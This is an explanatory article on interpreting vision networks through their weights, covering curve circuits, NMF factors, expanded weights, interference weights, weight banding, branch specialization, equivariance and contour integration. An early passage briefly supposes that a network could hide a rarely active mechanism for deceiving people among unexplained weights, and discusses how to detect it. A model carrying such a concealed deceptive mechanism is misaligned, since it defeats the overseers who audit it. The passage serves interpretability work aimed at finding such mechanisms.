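One reader doubted that understanding small pieces leads to understanding the whole, and gave the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which squares on a grid switch on and off according to fixed rules. A square's next state is easy to predict, but predicting its state a million steps later seems to require simulating everything that could affect it. Another reader replied that a trained network is different because training ties it to the real world, where structures such as trees and cars recur. A third added that even the Game of Life has many stable patterns that make prediction easier. These replies give a reason to expect recognisable circuits in a network, but they don't show that researchers can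 combine explanations of many circuits into an explanation of the whole.

Another worry was that researchers might explain 95% of the weights while the other 5% contained something important, such as a mechanism for deceiving people. One reply was to rebuild the network from the parts that researchers understand and measure how much performance it loses. A large loss would count against the explanation, but a small loss wouldn't rule out a mechanism that is rarely active. Similarly, switching off the bed unit in the scene classifier barely changed overall accuracy but greatly reduced accuracy for youth hostels.

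The readers also disagreed about whether something important could stay hidden by accident. One thought it would have to be actively concealed. Another thought some computations might be hard to untangle, and cited the finding that adversarial examples exploit patterns that are real but incomprehensible to people.

One reader raised a more technical objection, based on residual networks. In these networks, some of which have over a hundred layers, each block of layers adds its output to the activations it received instead of replacing them. The reader thought this looked more like a continuous "massaging" of the data than a decision tree that people could follow, and considered the success of such networks evidence against the claims in "Zoom In". Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in a residual network, ResNetV2-50, so at least some familiar features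 form there, though this doesn't establish how the later blocks use them.

*Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) objects, as Daniel Filan did, that manual analysis doesn't scale to large models, and proposes finding circuits automatically.

### Plotting the weights between two neurons

Once a researcher has chosen one neuron from each of two neighbouring layers, the weights between them form a small grid, often 3×3 or 5×5. *Visualizing Weights* describes a simple way to study these grids:

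1. Choose the output neuron to explain.
2. Rank the neurons in the previous layer by the size of their weights to it, ignoring whether these are positive or negative, and keep the largest.
3. Put a feature visualization next to each neuron to serve as its name.
4. Draw the grid for each connection, with different colours for positive and negative weights.

In the CVPR slides, Olah explains that a picture is more memorable and informative than a label such as "4b:409".

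The following grids, with invented numbers, show the weights from two line detectors to one later neuron:

```
from a horizontal-line detector     from a vertical-line detector
   0     0     0                       0   -0.2    0
 -0.2   0.3   0.5                      0    0.3    0
   0     0     0                       0    0.5    0
```

The neuron responds to a horizontal line running right from the centre together with a vertical line running down from it, which form the upper left corner of a rectangle. If each line detector has activation 1 wherever its line is present, the corner gives a sum of 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. A cross gives only 1.2, because two of its arms fall on negative weights, and a single horizontal line across the whole grid gives 0.6. With a bias of −1.2, the neuron would fire for the corner but not for the cross or the line.

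This interpretation depends on what the input neurons detect. If they detected red and green instead of lines, the same weights would describe a neuron that detects red on the right and green below.

A variation of the method makes one feature visualization for each position in the grid, based on the weights from all input neurons at that position. For a neuron that detects cars, the upper positions show windows and the lower ones show wheels. This gives a quick overview, but it can mislead if the neuron responds to several unrelated things at the same position.

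### Reducing many weights to a few factors

There are 122,880 pairs of neurons between mixed3a and mixed3b. Looking through them all at one grid per second would take 34 hours. But many of a neuron's inputs have similar roles, and non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) can group them.

NMF approximates a table of numbers as a sum of a few simpler tables, each the product of one column and one row with no negative entries. Suppose a neuron receives input from two detectors for leaves and two for bark, with these weights at three heights:

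| Position | Leaf 1 | Leaf 2 | Bark 1 | Bark 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Two factors reproduce the table exactly:

```
leaf factor:  positions (2, 1, 0) × inputs (1, 2, 0, 0)
bark factor:  positions (0, 1, 2) × inputs (0, 0, 1, 3)
```

The neuron responds to leaves above bark, as on a tree. The middle row, for example, is 1 × (1, 2, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1, 3). In a real network, a 5×5 filter with 256 inputs has 6,400 weights, while three factors need 3 × (25 + 256) = 843 numbers. Weights can be negative, so Voss and colleagues use a variant called one-sided NMF. They show three factors as red, green and blue, so any neuron's weights become a small colour picture. They can also make a feature visualization of each factor to see what it represents.

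The same factors sometimes explain a whole family of neurons. For example, two factors, one for fine detail and one for its absence, account for much of the input to the high-low frequency detectors.

Factors have disadvantages too. A single factor can mix unrelated inputs, as a polysemantic neuron does. It also doesn't behave like a neuron, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons have weighted sums of 3 and −2, applying the ReLU to each gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3, but applying it to their combined sum gives 1. And if every neuron has its own set of factors, researchers can't easily combine the explanations of individual neurons into a larger explanation.

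Weights can also be factored with singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in a table without requiring the numbers to be non-negative. Brown describes a project that applied this method to the layers of image classifiers. The researchers then studied the resulting directions with the usual tools for single neurons, such as feature visualizations and example images.

### Multiplying weights across layers

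An important connection may pass through several layers. To summarise it, researchers multiply the weights along every path from an early neuron to a later one and add up the results. In matrix form:

```
two layers:        y = W₂ ReLU( W₁ x )
expanded weights:  E = W₂ W₁
```

These products are called expanded weights. *Visualizing Weights* usually computes them by measuring how the later neuron responds to small changes in the earlier one, after removing the ReLUs or replacing them with linear operations.

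Researchers often need expanded weights even between neighbouring layers of InceptionV1. To save computation, many of its filters first reduce the input to far fewer channels, called a bottleneck. Bottleneck neurons are often polysemantic, so it is easier to skip them and study the connections between the wider layers on either side. Most of the weights that Olah and colleagues show in "Zoom In" are expanded weights of this kind, and they acknowledge that this calculation ignores one ReLU.

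Expanded weights can reveal a simpler pattern. For example, mixed3b:208 detects a black-and-white centre. Its largest inputs come from several mixed3a neurons that distinguish black and white from colour. Expanding the weights back to conv2d2 shows that, together, these inputs detect the absence of colour in the middle.

Ignoring the ReLU causes no error in these weights when every neuron in between is active, because the ReLU then leaves its input unchanged. But many neurons, including the curve detector mixed3b:379, are inactive most of the time.

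The boundary detectors in mixed3b, which respond to a change in detail in either direction, show how badly expanded weights can fail. As a simplified version, let L and R be the amount of detail on the left and right of a boundary:

```
A = ReLU( L − R )
B = ReLU( R − L )
boundary = A + B = |L − R|
```

L has a weight of +1 to A and −1 to B, and both A and B have a weight of +1 to the boundary detector. The expanded weight from L is therefore (+1 × +1) + (−1 × +1) = 0. The weight from R is also 0, which suggests that the detector ignores both sides. Its actual output depends on them entirely:

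| L | R | A | B | Output | Effect of raising L by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

More detail on the left excites the detector in one situation and inhibits it in another. The expanded weights add these effects together, so they can cancel. Voss and colleagues found an example in mixed3b:345. The neuron conv2d2:89 strongly affects the high-low frequency detectors that feed into mixed3b:345, yet its expanded weights to mixed3b:345 are close to zero. The complex Gabor neurons in conv2d1 compute the same kind of absolute value, so their expanded weights from the pixels should largely cancel too.

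*Visualizing Weights* suggests some remedies but leaves them for future work. Researchers could look for the strongest positive effect that one neuron can have on another, which in the example is +1. They could also measure the effect on a particular image, or do so on many images and group the results into typical cases. The image-based options would find both cases in the table only if the chosen images include them, so they give up some of the advantage of reading weights.

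Another solution is to build networks whose weights describe such interactions directly. *Bilinear Decomposition* studies networks with bilinear layers, in which each output is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. A boundary detector in such a layer could compute (L − R)² = L² − 2LR + R², whose weights of 1, −2 and 1 don't cancel. The method can find adversarial examples for an image classifier from its weights, but it applies only to networks with bilinear layers.

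### How much do the small weights matter?

Researchers who rank connections by size leave many small weights unexamined. Voss and colleagues write that they don't know how much these weights matter, and suspect that something important may be hidden among them when neurons are polysemantic. Even for the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

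Small weights can have a large combined effect. Suppose a neuron has ten inputs with weights of 0.5 and 246 with weights of 0.03, and every input has an activation of 1. The ten large weights contribute 5. If the small ones are all positive, they contribute about 7.4, but if half are negative, they cancel out and contribute nothing. The sizes of the weights aren't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth, because the total also depends on their signs and on which inputs are active together.

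The best measurements of this problem come from language models. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) expanded a model with 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights between interpretable parts, such as words and features. They estimated how much each weight affects the model's output and, for a sample of the weights, measured whether each one makes predictions better or worse.

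A weight's size was a poor guide to its importance. For the input fragment "IN", the largest direct weight supports "utions" as the next fragment, which would spell "INutions". That string never occurs in the training data, so the weight only does harm. Turner, Wu and Batson call it an interference weight, a side effect of passing many connections through a space with too few dimensions. In other cases the largest weights were useful, such as those from a feature for Chinese text that support Chinese characters.

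Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the model's prediction error by only about 0.01, compared with a total of about 3.3 at the end of training. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the error far more. But almost half of the sampled weights were helpful on average, which would leave tens of millions to interpret in a single-layer model.

InceptionV1's bottlenecks also pass many connections through a few channels, so some of its large expanded weights could be interference too. The study of the tiny language model doesn't show how common this is in vision networks. *Circuit Insights* (2025) assumes that the strongest weights in language models tend to matter across contexts, but its case study gave this mixed support. One strong connection between two features was also active on the sentence it examined, but the words with the largest weights to one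 of those features were essentially random.

Interference weights have changed how some of the original advocates of reading weights work. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain that they began to study attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrived at its output for one input, mainly to avoid this problem. They still want explanations that cover all inputs, and consider interference a central obstacle to finding them.

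*Visualizing Weights* had raised the hope that sparse networks, in which most weights are zero, would avoid the long tail. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tested this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using language models trained on computer code. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They reduced each model to the smallest circuit that could do a given task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. One circuit, which selects a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text, had 12 nodes and 9 connections.

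Another circuit estimated how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a long list would dilute this signal and cause the full model to make mistakes. Understanding the weights had thus helped them predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. However, such models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

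### Horizontal stripes in the last layer

Some patterns become visible only when researchers compare the weights of many neurons. Ludwig Schubert noticed in NMF pictures of InceptionV1 that almost all the neurons near the end of the network had horizontal stripes in their weights. He first thought the stripes were a bug. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) found the same stripes in the last convolutional layers of ResNet50 and VGG19, but not in AlexNet.

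A stripe means that a neuron's weights are similar across each row of the filter but differ between rows. The neuron's response therefore depends on whether one feature is above or below another, but not on whether it is to the left or right. Petrov and colleagues suspected that this compensates for global average pooling, which replaces each neuron's grid of activations with its average and so discards whether a feature was at the top or bottom of the image. Many networks have this step near the end, but AlexNet does not.

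To test this, they built a simpler network that reliably developed stripes and trained modified versions of it on ImageNet:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| All images rotated by 90 degrees | Vertical stripes |
| Global average pooling removed | No stripes |
| Averaging only along each row, which preserves height | No stripes in the last layer, but clear ones in the layer before |

When the photographs were rotated, the stripes turned with them, which rules out a bug or a numerical accident. The stripes evidently reflect something about the images, presumably that photographs have a consistent top and bottom.

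Removing the pooling is less conclusive. The network's final layer then received 49 numbers from each neuron instead of one, and needed 49 times as many weights. The network also overfitted, meaning it learned peculiarities of the training images that don't apply to new ones. Any of these differences might have affected the stripes. The result for averaging along rows surprised the researchers, because if stripes exist only to save information about height before it disappears, a network that keeps this information shouldn't need them in any layer.

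Petrov and colleagues repeated the rotation and pooling experiments with InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, training each from scratch. Rotation turned the stripes in all three. When they removed the pooling, the stripes disappeared in InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but not in VGG19, so pooling can't be the whole explanation. The researchers couldn't say whether stripes are good or bad for a network. Stripes seem to encode useful information, but a network that could preserve information about height in some other way might have more capacity for other features.

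### Branches that specialise

Each of InceptionV1's mixed layers splits its filters into four parallel branches, which can't use one another's results until the end of the layer. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) reports that neurons with related functions tend to be in the same branch.

An early example is AlexNet, whose designers split the first two layers into separate halves to train the network on two graphics processors. In the first layer, black-and-white Gabor filters formed in one half and colour detectors in the other. The same division appeared when researchers retrained AlexNet, split the early layers of other networks, or trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet.

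InceptionV1 has clear examples in its hidden layers, especially in the branches with 5×5 filters, which are the smallest:

| Layer | Neurons in the 5×5 branch | Family | Members in that branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 32 of 256 | black and white versus colour | 9 of 9 |
| mixed3b | 96 of 480 | curves, circles, spirals and related shapes | 30 of 30 |

If the network placed neurons at random, the chance of the mixed3a result would be less than one in 100 million, and the chance of the mixed3b result would be less than one in 10²⁰. These odds rule out random placement, even allowing for the researchers' choice of striking examples, but they don't show the cause.

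*Branch Specialization* acknowledges that larger filters might be better suited to curves, but points out that mixed3a and mixed3b are neighbouring layers with similar features. If filter size were the only reason, we would expect the 5×5 branch of mixed3a to contain curve detectors and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b to contain colour detectors, but neither does. The article suggests that specialization reinforces itself during training, though nobody tested this explanation directly. Once the first part of a branch has some features that are useful for detecting curves, the second part can form curve detectors more easily, which in turn makes those early features more useful.

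The researchers also asked whether branches create these groups or just make existing ones visible. They took networks with no branches in the first two layers and applied singular value decomposition to the absolute values of the weights between those layers. This shows which first-layer neurons tend to connect to the same second-layer neurons, whether by exciting or inhibiting them. The strongest pattern separated colour from black and white, and the next seemed to separate fine detail from coarse.

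This suggested that a network with more than two branches would also divide its neurons by level of detail. The researchers trained a small network with four branches in the first layer. One branch contained black-and-white neurons for fine detail, another contained colour neurons for coarse patterns, and the other two contained neurons for intermediate detail. The successful prediction is better evidence than the original observation, although it concerns only the first layer, where features are simplest.

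Bozoukov (2025) looked for specialization deeper in InceptionV1, using features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. The paper gives examples from mixed4a to mixed4e and argues that similar features tend to appear in branches with the same filter size from one layer to the next. This consistency is some evidence that filter size helps explain the specialization.

Residual networks may have a less obvious kind of branch. For two blocks f₁ and f₂ and an input x₀:

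```
x₁ = x₀ + f₁( x₀ )
x₂ = x₁ + f₂( x₁ )
   = x₀ + f₁( x₀ ) + f₂( x₀ + f₁( x₀ ) )
```

The blocks work side by side, like branches, if f₂ mainly uses x₀, and in sequence if f₂ depends on what f₁ added. Voss and colleagues report that blocks typically specialise in very deep residual networks such as ResNet-152, but they give no counts like those for InceptionV1. This specialisation partly answers the objection from the Alignment Forum, since a network can adjust its activations gradually while each block has a distinct job. Voss and colleagues also expect the running total that the blocks share to be unusually polysemantic, and recommend studying the neurons inside the blocks instead.

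## The curve-detecting algorithm, read from the weights and rebuilt by hand

The ten curve neurons of mixed3b are a good test of whether people can read an algorithm from weights, because response tests had already shown what these neurons detect and only four layers lie between them and the pixels. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues followed the weights back through those layers and described the algorithm. They then set the weights of a new network by hand to implement the same algorithm.

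### From edges to curves in five layers

InceptionV1 assembles a curve from shorter pieces, and those from still shorter ones:

| Layer | Detectors | What they combine |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Gabor filters, for edges at one angle | pixels |
| conv2d1 | proto-lines, which respond whichever side of the edge is brighter | Gabor filters at similar angles |
| conv2d2 | lines and tiny curves | proto-lines at neighbouring positions |
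| mixed3a | early curves | lines and tiny curves |
| mixed3b | curves with a radius of about 60 pixels | early curves and lines |

From the proto-lines onwards, a neuron for a larger shape has positive weights from detectors of smaller pieces wherever those pieces would lie along the shape's tangent. The tangent at a point on a curve is the straight line that touches the curve there and runs in the same direction. At the top of an arch the tangent is horizontal, so a short horizontal line there is evidence for an arch. On the left shoulder the tangent rises to the right, so an arch detector has positive weights there from detectors of rising lines.

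The rule explains the neurons' weaker responses to angles and straight edges, which also line up with the tangent at some point. *Curve Detectors* treats these responses as a natural extension of the algorithm, so they needn't mean that the neurons have a second function. It also suggests that the neurons may get their tolerance for different radii from the nested-curve neurons of conv2d2.

The weights also suggest an explanation for "combing", the curve detectors' preference for small lines that stick out from a curve at right angles. A curve detector shouldn't respond to a striped texture, so lines beside the curve and parallel to it should inhibit the detector. A negative weight would achieve this, but strong stripes could then cancel out any amount of evidence for the curve. The network may use a less direct method, because its edge detectors in conv2d1 are inhibited by lines at right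 angles to the ones they detect.

Suppose a curve neuron has a weight of 0.5 from a detector of perpendicular lines. On an ordinary background, that detector has an activation of 2, so it contributes 1 to the curve neuron's input. Parallel stripes can lower the detector's activation to 0 but no further, so they reduce the curve neuron's input by at most 1. As a side effect, a perpendicular line excites the curve neuron. *Curve Detectors* offers this only as one possible explanation.

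### A small weight grid, worked through

Olah and colleagues describe in detail the last step, from the early curves of mixed3a to the curves of mixed3b. A 5×5 grid of expanded weights links each pair of neurons. When both neurons prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form the shape of the curve, with small negative weights or zeros around them. When the early neuron prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative.

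The following example uses invented numbers and a smaller grid. The output neuron detects arches, and its inputs are an early arch detector and an early detector of bowl shapes:

```
from the early arch detector      from the early bowl detector
   0    0.5    0                     0   -0.5    0
  0.4    0    0.4                  -0.4    0   -0.4
   0     0     0                     0     0     0
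```

An arch passes through the middle left, top centre and middle right of the grid. If the early arch detector has an activation of 1 at those three places, it contributes 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.3. A bowl passes through the middle left, bottom centre and middle right. The early bowl detector then contributes −0.4 + 0 − 0.4 = −0.8. A horizontal line across the middle is a poor match for both early detectors, so let each have an activation of 0.5 all along it. With a bias of −0.3, the results are:

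| Stimulus | From arch detector | From bowl detector | Sum with bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 1.3 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Three small arches stacked in the middle column | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Horizontal line | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Bowl | 0 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0 |

The neuron barely responds to the stacked arches, which contain the right pieces in the wrong places. The other rows fall in the same order as the photographs did for mixed3b:379, from matching curves through straight lines to opposing curves. The line and the bowl both produce an activation of zero, so the activations alone don't distinguish them, but the negative weights show that the bowl counts against an arch.

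The real circuit has more inputs than this, including early curve detectors at intermediate orientations. Olah and colleagues point out that an early curve detector with a slightly different orientation often has stronger positive weights on the side of the curve it fits better. In the example, a detector tilted to match the left shoulder would have its largest weight at the middle left.

### One explanation for many neurons

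The other curve neurons in mixed3b follow the same plan at other angles. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe this symmetry. A function f is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as a corresponding transformation of its output:

```
f( g · x ) = g · f( x )
```

For the curve family, x is an image, f(x) is the list of the neurons' activations at one position, and g is a rotation. Suppose four curve neurons prefer curves facing up, right, down and left, and a photograph gives them activations of (5, 1, 0, 1). After the photograph is rotated a quarter turn clockwise, the activations should be (1, 5, 1, 0), with each number moved to the next neuron.

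Convolutional networks have this property for shifts of the image by design, since they apply the same filter everywhere. InceptionV1's design doesn't require it for rotations. The rotated copies formed during training, and the property holds only approximately because the ten curve neurons are unevenly spaced in orientation. Gorton later partly filled the gaps between them with combinations of neurons.

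InceptionV1 contains several other symmetries. A line looks the same after half a turn, so line detectors repeat every 180 degrees, and detectors of cross-hatched textures repeat every 90. Circle detectors come in many sizes, usually small in early layers and large in later ones. Colour detectors come in different hues. Hue and rotation interact in a neuron that compares green on the left with purple on the right, because swapping the two colours gives the same neuron as rotating it by 180 degrees. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common and mirrored pairs become more common.

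### Three kinds of equivariant circuit

The symmetry among the neurons reflects a symmetry in their weights, whose form depends on whether the inputs, the outputs or both change with the transformation. The opposite of an equivariant family is an invariant feature, which responds the same way however the image is rotated.

Invariant features can produce an equivariant family. InceptionV1 has neurons that compare a black-and-white area on one side with a coloured area on the other. Their main inputs are a general signal for colour and another for its absence, neither of which depends on direction. The direction comes entirely from the weights, which are positive for colour on one side and negative for colour on the other. Each neuron in the family has this pattern turned to a different angle.

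An equivariant family can also feed an invariant feature. For example, detectors for a boundary between green and purple, each for a different direction, combine into a neuron that responds to green surrounded by purple. The boundary surrounds the centre, so each detector has its positive weights in a different place. Similarly, a small-circle neuron in the early layers has positive weights from edges perpendicular to the circle's radius. If the edges run along the radius instead, the neuron detects diverging lines. Small curves also combine into a small circle, and later layers repeat this pattern with larger curves and a larger circle.

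In the most complex kind, both inputs and outputs belong to equivariant families, and the weights depend on the relation between the two neurons. The curve circuit is an example. Olah and colleagues picked four early curves and four later ones, spaced 90 degrees apart. There are 16 grids of weights between them, but only four possible differences in angle, so four grids are enough to describe all 16 if the symmetry is exact. In general:

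```
weight( a → b ) = weight( T(a) → T(b) )
```

Here T replaces each neuron with its transformed copy. For rotations, the grid of weights has to turn as well.

The relation can hold for hue instead of rotation. A neuron that compares a colour in the centre with its surroundings is excited by earlier neurons for the same hue and inhibited by those for slightly different hues, while its weights from neurons for very different hues are near zero. A circuit can also treat two symmetries differently. Line detectors are excited by a change of colour across the line and inhibited by a change along it. Their weights rotate with the line, but their response doesn't depend on which two colours are involved.

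By a rough estimate, equivariance reduces the number of parameters to explain in the curve circuit by a factor of about 50, from about 50,000 to 1,000. Ten rotated copies of a single neuron would account for only a factor of ten. The reduction is larger because many of the earlier neurons also belong to rotated families.

Olah and colleagues warn, however, that a neuron in a family may have slightly different wiring or a small exception, which someone studying only the template would miss. They also chose the curve neurons in their example for their clean weights and even spacing. Researchers must also find the families first, which took the team a lot of work.

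To check that they weren't imposing the families on the network, Olah and colleagues trained another model on ImageNet, loosely based on InceptionV1. They forced half its neurons to have 16 rotated copies and the other half to ignore rotation. The model classified images very badly because they hadn't tuned it, but at the level of mixed3b it had learned counterparts of several InceptionV1 families, including curves, object boundaries and parted fur. The design guaranteed rotated copies, so only the choice of patterns counts as evidence, and the team had predicted these patterns from studying InceptionV1. They compared the families by looking at feature visualizations, so the evidence is suggestive rather than precise.

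### Finding symmetries automatically

*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) automated the search for families in mixed3b. Gorton ran InceptionV1 on 32 versions of each image, consisting of 16 rotations and their mirror images, and recorded the activations at corresponding positions. A crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, then learned to predict the activations for all 32 versions from the original's alone. Each crosscoder feature therefore has 32 blocks, which describe how the layer responds as the feature turns.

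To check whether two features were copies of each other, Gorton rearranged the blocks of one as a rotation or reflection would and measured how closely the result matched the other. Clusters based on this measure largely matched the families the team had made by hand. An ordinary sparse autoencoder separated the families less clearly. The blocks within a feature also showed its symmetry. Curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, while a line feature did so after half a turn.

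This is useful support for the families because the method had no access to the team's labels. But the test isn't entirely neutral, since the distance measure is built to treat rotated copies as nearly identical, and Gorton judged the clusters by eye on a two-dimensional map.

Copies at different scales are harder to find within one layer, because they usually form in different layers. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, looked for them in a residual network. If a block's input represents a small version of a pattern and the block adds a larger version to it, the sum responds to both sizes. This single addition is an equivariant-to-invariant circuit.

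Longon generated an image to excite each of the sum's two inputs, then checked whether doubling the size of the image raised the activation of the block's own result and whether the sum responded about equally to both inputs' preferred images. About 18% of the neurons in each of two middle blocks passed. Switching them off reduced accuracy on enlarged photographs slightly more than switching off other neurons did, after allowing for the damage on normal photographs, and this effect was consistent across degrees of enlargement. Longon notes that a circuit-level analysis would be more definitive, since a large and a small version of the same feature should have correspondingly scaled weights.

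### Setting the weights by hand

People can find a story in many patterns, so someone reading an algorithm from weights can always fall into wishful thinking. Olah and Cammarata therefore tried to rebuild the curve detectors using only their description of the algorithm. Olah calls the result a "clean room" reimplementation, a software engineering term for rewriting a program without copying its code. A small Python program set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, with curve detectors in the last layer.

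A short program can do this because the rule is so regular. As a simplified illustration, and not the formula they used, the weights from line detectors to a curve neuron could be

```
weight(position, line angle) =
    strength(position) × cos( 2 × (line angle − tangent angle) )
```

where the strength is positive along the curve and zero elsewhere, and the tangent angle is that of the curve at the given position. A line along the tangent gets the full positive weight, because cos 0° = 1. A line at 45 degrees to it gets zero, and one at right angles gets the full negative weight. To make a neuron for another orientation, the program would rotate the whole pattern and add the same angle to every tangent.

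The team then compared the handmade neurons with the originals on drawn curves, and *Curve Circuits* reports that the two responded similarly across a range of radii and orientations. This is a demanding test, because a faulty description could produce errors in many of the circuit's roughly 50,000 parameters, and an error in an early layer would carry over into every later one. The handmade values weren't taken from the trained network, so the match couldn't have come from copying details of the weights that nobody understood. However, Olah had spent about two years studying the network's neurons, so this tested an understanding he had built up over that time.

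The handmade neurons were not robust to changes in colour and texture, whereas the originals respond to curves of almost any appearance. Some of what the handmade neurons lack is visible in the trained network's weights. For example, the trained line detectors receive input from colour-contrast neurons of all hues, so a boundary between two equally bright colours can still excite them. Cammarata also found that the network's shape neurons receive increasingly sophisticated texture and colour signals from layer to layer. Lines and tangents explain how the network recognises the shape of a curve, but much of the difficulty of finding curves in photographs lies in handling colour and texture through these additional inputs.

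The reconstruction shows that the described algorithm is sufficient to produce similar responses to drawn curves. It doesn't establish that InceptionV1 uses the algorithm, since two different programs can give the same output. The evidence that InceptionV1 does use it comes from the trained weights, which have the predicted signs in the predicted places.

Neither of them shows that the trained neurons do nothing else. The drawn curves varied in the properties that the algorithm was designed to handle, so the comparison would have missed a second function triggered by, say, a particular kind of fur. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the weights that anything else makes the neurons fire, but they left many small weights unexplained. A comparison on drawings also can't explain the large share of mixed3b:379's activation on photographs that the hand labels didn't attribute to curves. To explain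 that activation, the handmade neurons would have to match the originals on ordinary photographs, including those that excite them weakly.

### Joining edges across gaps

The drawn curves were unbroken, but in photographs a branch or shadow often interrupts an outline. People easily join the visible parts, which vision scientists call contour integration. Many have attributed this ability to connections between neurons in the same layer of the brain, or to feedback from later layers. InceptionV1 has neither, because information flows through it in only one direction.

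Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, tested whether AlexNet, a purely one-directional network, can join separate edges. They used images containing 256 small striped patches. In half of the images, 12 patches lined up along a path. In the other half, the patches at those positions pointed in random directions. They then measured how well a simple classifier could distinguish the two kinds of image using the activations of one layer. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

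With random weights, AlexNet never exceeded 60% accuracy. It reached 68% at best after ordinary training on ImageNet, and 94.3% after further training on the contour task. The later layers did much better than the early ones. To test whether the trained network relied only on neighbouring patches pointing in similar directions, Doshi and colleagues moved the patches sideways off the path without changing their directions. A shift of 8 pixels, half a patch's width, reduced its accuracy almost to chance, so the network had also learned to depend on patches continuing one another.

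They also built versions of AlexNet, called PinholeNets, with the same number of layers and filters but in which each neuron sees only a small part of the image. The figures below are for the fifth layer. The AlexNet in the last row had only half the usual training, to make its ImageNet accuracy comparable:

| Network | Area a neuron sees (pixels) | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on contours |
|---|---|---|---|
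| P11 | 11×11 | 45.6% | 52.3% |
| P17 | 17×17 | 49.3% | 57.0% |
| P31 | 31×31 | 54.5% | 61.8% |
| P33 | 33×33 | 53.9% | 70.7% |
| AlexNet | 195×195 | 50.2% | 89.3% |

The PinholeNets classify photographs about as well as the half-trained AlexNet but are far worse at finding contours. Letting a later layer combine information from the whole image helped P31 and P33, though not enough to match AlexNet. Finding contours seems to require a series of layers, like those in the curve circuit, in which each neuron joins a few pieces and covers a slightly larger area than the neurons before it.

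Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet as well as in InceptionV1, so the 68% result means that a network can have these detectors and still represent broken contours poorly. A simple classifier may miss information that later layers could extract, but the large gain from further training suggests that ordinary training leaves much of this ability undeveloped.

Doshi and colleagues compared the networks with 78 people, who found contours harder to see the more sharply they bent. A network trained on contours of all kinds did not show this pattern, and its correlation with human accuracy on individual images was 0.19. One trained only on contours that turn by 20 degrees from patch to patch reached 0.77, close to the limit of about 0.79 set by the variation between people. The researchers picked 20 degrees because that network matched people best out of 16, so the 0.77 is partly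 due to selection, although readouts from other layers gave similar best angles.

Much larger networks pick up some of this ability without special training. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people and 1,038 models fragmented outlines of everyday objects. Each had to choose the object's category from 12 options, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time. With 35% of the fragments left, people were right half the time, while the models were barely above chance on average, even with a classifier fitted to similar images. Only models trained on billions of images began to approach human accuracy. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that also handles text, came close to matching people.

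Some of the outlines consisted of short line segments and others of dots, which have no direction. People did better with segments, as expected if they join pieces along the tangent. The models did too, and the advantage was larger in models trained on more images (a correlation of 0.59). Lonnqvist and colleagues also trained small networks on fragmented images. In the cue-conflict test, these networks relied more on shape than the network that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on repainted photographs, but they became slightly worse at recognising ordinary colour images.

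Across the 1,038 models, the amount of training data mattered far more than the type of architecture. This doesn't necessarily contradict the PinholeNet result, because nearly all the models in the survey were standard designs in which later neurons can draw on large parts of the image. Comparing them can't show what happens when a network lacks that property.

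## High-low frequency detectors, in artificial networks and in mice

Nobody had predicted the high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a. They therefore help to answer a doubt about the circuits approach, which is that perhaps researchers can read a circuit only when they already know what to look for. Curve detectors leave room for this doubt, because people expected vision networks to contain them and neuroscientists had already found similar cells in animals. Olah and colleagues write that the high-low frequency detectors confused them at first and seemed simple only in retrospect. In January 2021, Ludwig Schubert, Chelsea Voss and three colleagues published a full account of the family in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*.

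### Fine texture next to a smooth area

Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness changes from one place to the next. Gravel, fur and printed text have a high spatial frequency, while a clear sky or an out-of-focus wall has a low one. A high-low frequency detector responds to fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other, as in this row of pixels:

```
fine texture  |  smooth area
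 0  9  0  9   |   4  4  5  5
```

On each side, the brightness values of the four pixels add up to 18, so a filter that subtracts the left total from the right gives 0, even though most people would see a boundary here.

The fifteen high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a prefer different directions. Schubert and colleagues tested their responses with methods much like those the team had used for curves. The photographs that activated them most strongly included a microphone's metal lattice and a hummingbird's head feathers, both in focus against a blurred background. But the neurons also fired where brushed metal met the shiny screen of an MP3 player, and for the text of a watermark. They detect a change in texture whether or not an object ends there, so they aren't boundary detectors.

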